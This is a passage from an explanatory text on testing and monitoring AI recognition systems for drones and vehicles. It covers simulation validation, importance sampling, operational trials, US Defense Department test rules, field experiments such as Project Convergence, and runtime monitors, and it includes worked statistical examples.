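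A model can also give the right answer on a generated image for the wrong reason. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real street scenes with versions from ten image generators. They used three fixed models, one that predicted a steering angle, one that marked the drivable area and one that marked the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. If the maps for a real scene and its generated version differ, the model probably relied on different parts of the picture.

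Neither similar outputs nor visual similarity between the real and generated images was more than a weak guide to whether the model's maps showed it using the same parts of both. A steering model might choose the same angle for both images but use the lane edges in the real one and an odd patch of sky in the generated one. A change in the weather could then affect the two cases differently. The maps also depend on the search settings, and Safaei and colleagues present them as a diagnostic tool, not as proof of safety.

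### Simulating the recogniser's mistakes

A tester can avoid artificial images altogether by using a perception-error model. The model takes the simulator's list of true object positions, adds the kinds of mistakes the recogniser makes, and passes the result to the decision software. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model for cars. It includes how errors change over time and how they depend on an object's position around the car and on conditions such as light or fog. One option is to fit separate models for day and night.

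The timing of errors can matter as much as their number. Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state process that switches between detecting an object and missing it. Suppose two recognisers each miss a truck 10% of the time, so a test that reports only the miss rate would score them the same. One loses the truck for 0.2 seconds at a time on average, and the other for 2 seconds. If the gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, the first recogniser has about 12 gaps longer than a second per hour of watching, and the second has about 109.

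Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues later fitted error models to public driving data and compared cameras, lidar and both together in a simulator (*PEM*, 2023). They found that standard accuracy measures don't fully capture how errors affect safety. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses a formula instead of a simulator to relate error rates to collisions. Using public traffic data, it estimates that a car would need to make no more than one perception error in 100,000 hours to be safer than human drivers. By the zero-failure rule, showing that rate directly would take about 300,000 hours without an error.

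An error model's accuracy is limited by the field data used to fit it. If the developer of the vehicle recogniser fits one to data from clear and hazy days, the simulator can draw falling snow, but the simulated recogniser will still make the mistakes expected in clear or hazy weather.

### Finding rare failures faster

Random simulation wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common and then gives each run a weight to correct for this. If p is the probability of a run under the model of real use, and q is its probability in the altered simulation, then for N runs:

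estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p/q over the runs that fail

Suppose a mission fails if the vehicle recogniser misses a truck on all three looks. In haze it misses 10% of trucks at each look, and the looks are independent, so the true failure rate is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary simulations would see one failure on average, which is too few for a useful estimate.

The tester now raises the simulated miss rate from 10% to 50%, and about 125 of the 1,000 runs fail. Each failed run contains three misses, and each miss was five times as likely as it should be, so the run's weight is (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. The estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.008 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 8% of the estimate, compared with 100% for ordinary simulation, which would need about 140 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

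The weights correct for the tester's deliberate change, but not for an error in p. Suppose 10% of the trucks are in fact in snow, where the recogniser misses 60% at each look. The real failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.6³, or about 2.3%. The simulation will still converge on 0.1%, and more runs will make the wrong answer look more precise.

Adaptive methods learn which changes to make. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained an error model on a detector's results for 37,498 objects in real traffic images. In their simulation, a car followed another at 70 km/h and had to stop when the car in front braked. They counted a gap below two metres as a crash. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crashes. After ten rounds of learning with 100 runs each, the adaptive method produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and estimated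 the crash probability at about 5 in a million billion.

A simple method that gave the detector a 50% chance of seeing the car at every step produced even more crashes, 77 in 100, but its estimated failure rate was lower by a factor of more than 10³³. Most of the crashes it generated were extremely unlikely under the error model, and a few large weights dominated the result. The reported standard error was only about 18% of the estimate, so it didn't reveal the problem. A high number of simulated failures therefore doesn't make an estimated failure rate trustworthy.

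Even the better estimate shouldn't be read as a crash rate on real roads. The error model had no information about weather or time of day, and it treated the detector's errors as independent of one another in any given situation. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and causes a crash only if it misses 20 images in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If low sun blinds the camera for those 20 images in one run in 10,000, the chance is at least 1 in 10,000.

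Adaptive search is better justified when engineers use it to find faults. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle moved into the truck's lane. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Collisions |
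|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing rewards a learning program for causing collisions through the most likely errors possible. It found many collisions, but they followed similar patterns and required errors that were less likely. The diffusion method, which trains a generator on the most dangerous runs so far, found fewer but more varied collisions. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the test. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the diffusion method's nine collisions to the planner, because the truck could still have braked in time, and classify the other four as unavoidable.

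Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor's errors rather than measuring them, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in use. They used a bell-shaped distribution that widens with distance, as an upper limit on what a specification would allow, and argue that a sensor within that limit should be at least as safe as the assumed one. But a real sensor could err in one direction for several seconds, for example because of mud, so limiting the size of each error isn't enough.

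### Checking a simulator against reality

Testers need some real runs in the missing conditions to find out whether a simulator can stand in for them. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing simulation results with physical test data and, where practical, running the system's actual software in the simulator. It treats simulation as a complement to live tests and refers testers to a separate department instruction on validating and accrediting simulations.

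The most informative comparison is between a real image and a simulated image of the same scene. For example, the tester films a truck in snow, records the distance, light, visibility and snow cover, and recreates the scene in the simulator. For fog, a chamber can provide real fog under controlled conditions. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, with two kinds of droplets and adjustable visibility. The chamber is only 30 metres long and 2 metres high, so it is better suited to testing a car's sensors than a drone's view of a distant truck.

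Suppose the tester of the vehicle recogniser makes 200 such pairs in snow:

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 80 | 40 |
| Found in reality | 10 | 70 |

The recogniser missed 60% of the 200 real trucks and 45% of their simulated versions, a difference of 15 points with a margin of ±6.6. The 40 trucks that it found only in simulation are worth examining because they may reveal an effect that the simulator lacks. Running 10,000 more simulated trucks and adding 15 points to their miss rate would give an estimate of 60% ±6.7 points, hardly better than the ±6.8 from the 200 real trucks alone. Extra simulated runs make this estimate much more precise only if the recogniser tends to miss the same trucks in simulation as in reality.

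The tester has to make this comparison separately for each condition class, because errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose the simulator gives a miss rate of 45% in snow instead of 60%, and 40% at night instead of 30%, with the other classes correct. The simulated field rate is then 14.0%, exactly the true rate, even though two of the four classes are wrong. A developer who relied on the simulator would put too much work into night and too little into snow.

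The real runs used for this check must be different from those used to build or adjust the simulator. Otherwise the tester learns only that the adjustment worked on the runs used to make it. Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish real data that go into a simulation from real evidence used to test claims made about it.

The tester then states the range of conditions in which the simulator has passed. For the vehicle recogniser, this might be "one truck in the open, in daylight, with 300 to 1,000 metres of visibility and up to 10 centimetres of snow". Results for 100 metres of visibility fall outside this range, even if those for 300 metres agreed well, because a fog formula that works in moderate fog can fail in thick fog. The statement should also name the version of the recogniser, because the tester must rerun at least some of the pairs after retraining.

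## Running operational trials

A simulation covers only the parts of the system that somebody has modelled. An operational trial tests the complete system, including the battery, radio link and crew, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. Each test against a truck costs far more in a trial than with stored images, and a badly planned trial can be as misleading as a lab test.

### Fixing the pass mark beforehand

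The tester first writes down what the system must achieve, what counts as a failure and how many failures are allowed. Suppose the buyer of the vehicle recogniser wants evidence that it misses fewer than 20% of trucks in the field. The tester plans 200 missions with one truck each, spread over many days and places so that the results are close to independent. A system that misses exactly 20% has about a 4% chance of missing 30 trucks or fewer, and a 6% chance of missing 31 or fewer. For 95% confidence, the tester therefore allows at most 30 misses.

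The recogniser's true miss rate is 14%, so it would pass about 70% of the time. In a trial of 400 missions with a limit of 66 misses, it would pass 93% of the time. A developer who is sure of the product therefore has a reason to want the longer trial.

Setting the limit after the trial makes the test easier to pass. If the recogniser missed 33 trucks, the buyer might accept it because 16.5% is below 20%. But a system with a true miss rate of 20% has a 12% chance of missing 33 or fewer, which is three times the risk the buyer had agreed to.

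The tester has to define failure with the same care. For the vehicle recogniser, a success might be a correct report that reaches the operator within ten seconds and places the truck within 50 metres of its true position. The tester also has to decide in advance whether a mission counts as a failure when the drone lands early with a flat battery, as it does for the person waiting for the report.

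### Conditions, users and equipment

The operational profile determines the mix of missions. For the vehicle recogniser, a trial of 200 missions has 100 on clear days, 50 in haze or rain, 30 at night and 20 in snow. Range officers cancel flights when it snows, which tends to upset this plan. If clear-day missions replaced the 20 in snow, the trial would measure a miss rate of about 8%. A cancelled mission therefore has to be rescheduled for the same conditions, even if the trial then lasts into the next winter.

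The operators should come from the units that will use the system and have only the training those units receive. The developer's engineers should stay away, because they know which settings to change and when to restart the software. The drone, its computer and the recogniser should be the production versions, and the tester should record their version numbers. If the developer changes the software during the trial, the tester should treat the runs before and after the change as two separate, smaller trials.

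An opposing team that chooses its own tactics can test the drone against tricks that a script might leave out, because it can watch the first missions, work out what the drone misses and adapt. The tester gives this team a budget and a goal, such as moving ten trucks past the drone unseen, and reports the missions flown against it separately from those that represent ordinary use.

The tester also needs a record of where each truck was, which a satellite-navigation logger on every truck can provide if its clock matches the drone's. Errors in this record distort the measured miss rate most when the true rate is low. If logger errors cause 3% of correct reports to be counted as misses, the measured miss rate rises from 60% to about 61% in snow, but from 2% to almost 5% on clear days.

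The developer could use images from the trial to train the next version, so the tester should withhold some for later tests. The developer still learns a little about the withheld images from each reported score, so the tester also has to add new ones.

Finally, the tester assigns each failure to a stage. In this invented example, the drone flies 200 missions in hot weather:

| Outcome | Missions |
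|---|---|
| The drone overheats and lands before it reaches the truck | 30 |
| The radio link drops | 17 |
| The recogniser misses the truck | 21 |
| The operator receives a correct report | 132 |

The operator received no correct report in 68 of 200 missions, or 34%. The recogniser had a chance to identify only 153 trucks and missed 21, or 14%. The test report should include both figures. A perfect recogniser would lower the overall failure rate only to 23.5%, so the developer should work on cooling first.

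The 14% miss rate may also be too low. If the drone lands early on the hottest afternoons, when warm ground hides a warm engine from a thermal camera, the recogniser is never tested on the trucks that are hardest to recognise. If it had missed half of the 47 trucks it wasn't tested on, its miss rate would have been 22%.

### What US rules ask for

Two Department of Defense texts cover many of these steps. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic developmental and operational tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. If the developer changes the system after its first operational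 test, the directive requires further testing.

The directive applies to weapons, so it would cover recognition software that guides a munition but might not cover the same software if it only marked trucks on a map.

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, 5000.101, took effect in December 2024 and is more specific about learned models. It requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training, validation or ordinary test data. The set must represent real operations, include some examples unlike the training data, and grow over time. A trusted agent helps maintain the test data, and the testers get access to the developer's training data so that they can compare the two.

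The manual also requires testers to define when a test is adequate. It gives two example measures: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. The second is similar to the combinatorial coverage described earlier. The manual sets no threshold for either measure, so a programme could meet the requirement with a weak criterion of its own.

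It also leaves a gap by allowing the independent set to contain real data, synthetic data or both. All the snow in the set could be artificial, and the earlier comparisons of artificial and real weather suggest that the resulting miss rate could be far from the true one. A buyer should ask for the number of real images in each condition class.

Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Simpson's recogniser would probably have done badly on both counts because it gave wrong answers with high confidence. After the system is fielded, testers also have to help detect data drift, a change in the incoming data, promptly.

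The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions. It is to be updated when test procedures for both mature. It would therefore only partly cover a system such as Maven, which combines computer vision with language models. The exclusion reasonably reflects what testers know how to do, but it means that the newest software is subject to the fewest rules.

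Both texts date from before the Pentagon cut its operational test office in May 2025. A tester should check for a newer version, or a waiver, before relying on either.

### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

Project Convergence is a series of large US Army field experiments. The sixth, Capstone 6, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). It took place at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, from the military news service DVIDS. It focused mainly on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that uses AI to help commanders plan and share information.

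The event had several features of a good operational trial. Ordinary soldiers used the equipment, its makers had to stay out of the training area, and a resident unit played the enemy and was free to choose its tactics. DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes how more than 100 specialists added simulated forces, including neighbouring divisions.

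Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, who directed the event, told Breaking Defense shortly before it began that the temperature had reached 106 °F (41 °C). The Wall Street Journal later reported a peak of about 43 °C, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*.

Most of the problems are described in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), which is based on four days at the site, and Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the overheated servers and failed batteries.

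| Problem | Part of the system | How soldiers coped |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite terminals overheated and carried less data | communications | laid T-shirts soaked in ice water on the antennas |
| Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated while hovering | cooling | kept it moving or landed early |
| Servers overheated; batteries ran down and wouldn't recharge | computing and power | no remedy reported |
| Drones lost their link behind ridges | communications | carried the antenna uphill or guided the drone by eye |
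| Jamming disturbed the video | communications | flew higher |
| Dust settled on a drone's lens | sensor | wiped it off |

Only the last row concerns perception, and in that case the soldiers dealt with the dust before take-off. One infantryman also wanted better optics on the Bolt-M for judging targets. None of these accounts gives an error rate for recognition software. Some drones could track a target automatically, but soldiers identified targets themselves from the video. The Wall Street Journal reports that the soldiers made little use of the drones' autonomy or AI tools. Minval Politika's claim that American AI systems proved unable to fight goes well beyond the failures it lists, which are mostly of cooling, power and radio.

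The short flights also don't establish what the Bolt-M can do. Anduril lists its range as more than 12 miles, and Sgt. Ramontez Bennett had flown it less than half that far. But the drones shared the airspace with other aircraft and had only short windows for flying, so soldiers chose to make more flights over shorter distances. According to the Wall Street Journal, they also wanted to save batteries and avoid losing drones. Faults that emerge only on long flights therefore had little chance to appear.

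Soldiers and officials reported that other equipment did well, though without published measurements. The Perimeter 8, a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone, flew by day and night. The scouts who flew the Neros Archer reported no crashes after they began using an antenna on a tripod. A platoon reduced to one armoured vehicle used a drone to find and destroy enemy vehicles without showing itself. Military officials told the Wall Street Journal that data-sharing tools had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two thirds.

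Some failures remain in dispute because measurements are missing. Cpl. Emiliano Lopez reported a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1 drone. Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect" and complained that operators had received very little training. Matching soldiers' complaints with digital logs can settle such disputes, and the Army's test command did this, but it focused its evaluation on NGC2. Observers took notes on lessons such as how to handle an overheating drone.

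Teledyne's complaint about training is also debatable. In September 2026, the officer in charge of the Army's small-drone programme said there was still work to do to get everybody trained, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. If many squads will receive drones before they have a qualified pilot, undertrained operators are typical users, and a trial with experts would overstate performance.

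Ten days in one desert cover few conditions. If a tester had flown the vehicle recogniser at Fort Irwin on clear days and at night, in the same ratio as in the field, the trial would have measured a miss rate of 8.5%, because it would have included no haze, rain or snow. An Arctic exercise would fill part of that gap, but it may be warmer than expected. Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026) describes soldiers in Alaska training one day at 18 °F (−8 °C), where −20 to −40 °F is usual for the time of year. The tester has to record the temperature on the day, since "tested in the Arctic" could refer to a mild day or a typical one.

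A desert can be an easy place to test. The Mojave is hard on electronics, but it has few of the buildings and other aircraft found around a city. In the U.S. Army's *Army contributes to DOW-wide augmentation of counter UAS capabilities*, Lt. Col. Brian Reynolds complained that counter-drone systems are usually tested in "a perfect world scenario" in the desert. He wanted a true live threat instead. In the exercise he helped plan at Fort McNair in Washington, pilots launched drones from several sides of the fort, including from inside it and from across the water.

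### The Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003

Friendly air traffic is among the hardest conditions to reproduce in a trial. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the system's performance in January 2005.

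By the Board's count, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. During the same campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Patriot's largely automatic operating method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Its crews had also learned to trust the software. A separate British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

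Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had a 2.4% chance of producing such a loss. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the rate was lower would take about 60,000 flights without a loss. Both figures are rough because an aircraft may pass several batteries in one sortie and flights on the same day are not independent.

Testers can learn more from a small trial by counting the errors that can lead to a loss. Suppose the system labels a friendly aircraft as a threat 100 times for every time a crew fires at one. Those 500 flights would then have a 91% chance of producing at least one false label. A false label wouldn't tell the tester the exact rate of losses, but it would show that only the crew can keep such an error from leading to a launch.

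More realistic trials wouldn't have been enough. The Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that this weakness had already appeared in many training exercises. Someone has to be responsible for acting on problems found in a trial, and able to delay deployment until the developer corrects them.

### How fast to field new systems

Capstone 6 was an experiment intended to inform purchases. Senior leaders called it a success on the day it ended and said they expected to send parts of NGC2 to more units. In August, the Army's test command was still working on the results and had none to share. By 21 September, the network was going to another large formation (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division had tested NGC2, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's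 *Army leaders*. That may be fair, but without a pass mark published beforehand, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the expansion.

Supporters of this approach have a strong practical case. The trial revealed the overheating while the Army was still choosing its equipment. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense that the Army should first see whether soldiers can make commercial equipment work before it spends four times as much on a special version. Another official, Joseph Welch, estimated that the new network costs at least 50% less than the old one. Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, who commanded the scouts, told DefenseScoop that in the desert "you're going to find things that you didn't know in a testing environment". Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said that the exercise let the Army check companies' claims about their products, according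 to Sky News Arabia.

Anduril has made a similar argument about its own failures. When the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on failed trials of its drones and of drone boats running its software, the company replied that it improves its products by testing constantly and failing often. After the Bolt-M overheated, Anduril told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to its procedures, software and cooling.

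Failures during development are a poor reason to reject a product, since a company that never has any may not be testing hard enough. But once Anduril changes the Bolt-M, the July flights are no longer good evidence about the drone that soldiers will receive, so somebody has to fly the new version in the heat. Fifty-nine hot flights without overheating would support a claim that fewer than 5% of such flights end in overheating, and a team could fly that many in a few days. By mid-September the Army had fielded 10,000 small drones of various types and was fielding another 30,000. A fault that grounded 5% of those 40,000 would affect 2,000 drones, so 59 flights is a small test by comparison.

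Competitions are another fast way to test. In the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, companies fly their drones on set missions and the winners receive large orders. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that 49 companies entered 79 types of drone in the qualifiers for the second round, with each company bringing 20 drones. The main event was to add night operations and more complex urban settings, with 120 drones from each entrant. These additions widen the coverage from one round to the next, and comparing products directly under the same conditions is a good way to rank them.

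A winner's score tends to overstate its reliability, though. Suppose 79 equally good drones each attack 20 targets, and every attack has a 70% chance of success. There is a 94% chance that at least one drone will hit 18 or more, so the winner will probably appear at least 90% reliable even though it is no better than the rest. The buyer needs to test the winner again on its own to estimate its true success rate.

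Those who want independent testing point out that the developer, and often the officials who back a project, benefit from a good result. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational tests and report to it on weapon programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to remove duplicate functions and any that the law didn't require, and estimated that this would save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after:

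| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Half of the posts were gone by January 2026, even after a partial recovery. Among the warfare areas, land recovered least, regaining one post, although a system that looks for trucks would naturally be tested there. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure from GAO, 126 posts with 106 of them filled, but the same low of 30.

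The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO's yearly figures fit better if 173 is the number left after the office removed about 90 programmes, although Breaking Defense describes it as the number before the removals. The office removed some programmes for harmless reasons, such as cancellation or merger, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Under the manual, the office must review and approve the test plans of programmes on its oversight list, so a programme that leaves the list loses that check.

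Staff told GAO that each of them now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. This is evidence of less scrutiny, though the staff have an interest in the size of their office. GAO's letter and tables don't link any weapon's failure to the cuts, and one year may be too short for such a failure to become visible.

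The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing and certification rules as possible obstacles to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive the law that bars a major weapon programme from full production until it completes its initial operational test. But Directive 3000.09 and the manual are department policy, so the board could waive their requirements for realistic conditions and withheld data.

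The legal protection is also weakest for the fastest-moving programmes. GAO asks whether Congress needs to set explicit requirements for DOT&E to oversee "middle tier" programmes, which are designed for rapid prototyping and fielding, and others that don't count as major programmes. A recogniser bought as a software update for an existing drone could easily not count as a major programme.

The two sides would disagree much less if they separated tests that take days from tests that have to wait for a season. Production software, ordinary users, a logger on each truck and a written pass mark add little delay to an exercise that is already planned. An independent tester can also attend an early experiment, as the Army's test command did at Fort Irwin. Testing in snow can add months, because a system that is ready in April may have to wait eight months for snow. The Army could field the vehicle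 recogniser in spring based on its trials on clear days, in haze and at night, and allow its use in snow only after a winter trial.

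## Monitoring after deployment and limiting use

If the Army fields the vehicle recogniser in spring and forbids its use in snow until a winter trial, someone still has to measure how often it fails in the permitted conditions, and a person or an automated system has to detect when snow starts to fall.

### Recording every encounter

A field failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of encounters, so the record has to include encounters in which nothing seemed to go wrong. For the vehicle recogniser, each entry would hold:

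- the time, the place and the measured conditions, such as visibility, light and ground cover
- the versions of the software and the camera
- the images and everything the recogniser reported, including stretches without a report
- what the operator did
- the ground truth, meaning what was really there, and how somebody found out

Many developers have only complaints and accident reports to monitor a system after deployment. Users notice a false alarm when they check it, but they learn of a miss only if the truck is found some other way, which is least likely in the conditions that hide trucks best. The following table uses the 2,000 trucks from the recogniser's invented log and assumes that users report 50% of misses on clear days, 40% in haze or rain, 20% at night and 10% in snow.

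| Condition class | Trucks present | Misses | Misses that users report | True miss rate | Miss rate from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Haze or rain | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10% | 4.3% |
| Night | 300 | 90 | 18 | 30% | 7.9% |
| Snow | 200 | 120 | 12 | 60% | 13.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 280 | 60 | 14.0% | 3.4% |

The last column divides the reported misses by the trucks that anyone knows about, which are those misses plus the 1,720 trucks the system found. If e is the true miss rate and r the share of misses that users report:

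miss rate from reports = re / (1 − e + re)

The result of 3.4% is close to the lab rate of 2.8%, so the field record would seem to confirm the lab test. If users began to report half of the misses in snow, the overall figure would rise to 5.9%, and the system would appear to have become worse even though the software had not changed.

To avoid this, the tester chooses which encounters to check before knowing how the system performed. An analyst can search the full video from randomly chosen flight hours and compare the trucks in it with the recogniser's reports. Rare conditions require more hours of video, because an audit with only 20 trucks in snow would measure the 60% miss rate to within 21 percentage points.

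Ground patrols offer another check if they look for trucks without using the recogniser's reports. Suppose they find half of the trucks by day, 20% at night and 10% in snow. The recogniser would have missed 65 of the 830 trucks they found, or 7.8%. This is still lower than the true miss rate, because the patrols and the recogniser both miss more trucks in the dark and in snow. Calculating the miss rate for each class separately and weighting by the field shares would correct that, but not the bias from a net that hides a truck from both.

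### Why ground truth is scarce in war

The opponent often holds the ground that a tester would need to inspect. An attack drone usually destroys its own camera, and one without a radio link sends nothing back. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion piece by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If so, its makers probably have no record of what its software recognised. Investigators couldn't tell from the wreck alone whether the software mistook the civilians for a military target.

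The reference data can be wrong too. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites a CNN report that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A tester who used the same intelligence as ground truth would have scored the strike as correct.

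Finding out what a strike hit also takes staff. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in early 2026.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor checks during use whether the system is still operating in conditions that testers covered. It needs no ground truth because it examines the surroundings and the sensor data rather than the system's outputs.

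The simplest monitors read instruments. For the vehicle recogniser, they could measure visibility, light, processor temperature and the delay between an image and its report. They could also detect mud on the lens, which appears as a patch that stays still while the ground moves past. The monitor compares each reading with the tested range, such as 300 to 1,000 metres of visibility, and raises an alarm if the reading falls outside it. This method is easy to test and explain, but it covers only the factors somebody listed, so it would give no alarm for a pedestrian in reflective strips.

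A second check looks for unfamiliar images. The developer reduces each training image to a few numbers, such as its brightness and contrast or values from inside the network, and records the mean and standard deviation of each. For a new image, if the numbers vary independently, the monitor calculates:

distance² = Σ ((value − mean) / standard deviation)²

Suppose brightness in the training images averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and contrast averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A snowy image with a brightness of 190 and a contrast of 35 is 3.5 standard deviations from the average in brightness and 2.5 in contrast, so its distance is √(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3. If both numbers follow bell curves, only 5% of familiar images have a distance above about 2.4, and a monitor with its limit there would reject the snowy image. But the distance is an imperfect guide to how difficult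 an image is. The monitor might stop the recogniser for a new paint colour that it handles well, and pass a truck under a net that looks like ordinary grass.

The monitor can also compare sensors. If a thermal camera detects a warm object where the daylight camera finds nothing, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The comparison works only when the sensors fail in different circumstances, as daylight and thermal cameras do.

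Designers usually make the monitor wait for several odd images in a row so that a single one doesn't stop a mission, but waiting leaves less time to react. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If its monitor takes two seconds to recognise fog and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to take over, the car travels about 130 metres before the driver has control.

### Confidence as an alarm

The cheapest monitor would use the recogniser's own confidence and stop it whenever that falls too low. A typical classifier gives each known type of vehicle a score and converts the scores into confidence. With two types:

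confidence in type 1 = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

Scores of 4 and 0 give the higher-scoring type a confidence of 98%. Scores of −8 and −12 give the same result because confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, even if the low scores mean that neither type fits. The confidences always add up to 100%, so a classifier whose only categories are types of army truck divides that total among them even when it receives a picture of a fire engine.

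Developers can adjust a system's confidence scores on held-out images until reports with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. The scores can become inaccurate when conditions change. In the earlier invented test, 75% of the system's reports were correct in an area with 200 trucks, but 23% were correct in a similar area with 20 trucks. An average confidence of 75% would be accurate in the first area and more than three times too high in the second, although the trucks looked the same.

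Average confidence also doesn't account for misses, because the system assigns no confidence to a truck it doesn't report. In the invented log, the recogniser reported 80 of the 200 trucks in snow. Its average confidence in those 80 could be high even though it missed the other 120.

Experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. In the darkest images from Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, the detectors' confidence scores no longer separated people from the background. Shaya's radar networks assigned familiar labels to most images of vehicle types that they hadn't seen from a nearby angle, although that result concerns labels, not confidence. Simpson's recogniser gave wrong answers with high confidence. Confidence may still help to rank reports in familiar conditions, but a monitor that relies on it alone is weakest when conditions are new.

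### A monitor that catches 80% of bad conditions

Suppose a monitor stops the vehicle recogniser in 80% of encounters at night or in snow, and wrongly stops it in 5% of the others. With the same 2,000 trucks, the expected results are:

| | Clear, haze or rain | Night or snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks present | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Encounters in which the monitor stops the recogniser | 75 | 400 | 475 |
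| Trucks left to the recogniser | 1,425 | 100 | 1,525 |
| Trucks the recogniser then misses | 66.5 | 42 | 108.5 |
| Miss rate while it is running | 4.7% | 42% | 7.1% |

The monitor halves the miss rate from 14.0% to 7.1%, but leaves the recogniser available for only 76% of the trucks. If nobody else looks for the rest, the army misses about 584 trucks, or 29%, which is twice as many as without a monitor. For the monitor to be worthwhile, a person who takes over would have to find at least 64% of the trucks in the stopped encounters, because the recogniser would have found that share. The calculation is different for a system that selects what to attack, because stopping it also prevents attacks on the wrong object, and missing a truck may do less harm than striking a bus.

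The table assumes that, within each group, the monitor lets through easy and hard encounters alike. A monitor that uses the recogniser's camera may fail on the same images. If the recogniser missed all 100 of the night and snow trucks that the monitor let through, its miss rate while running would be 10.9%.

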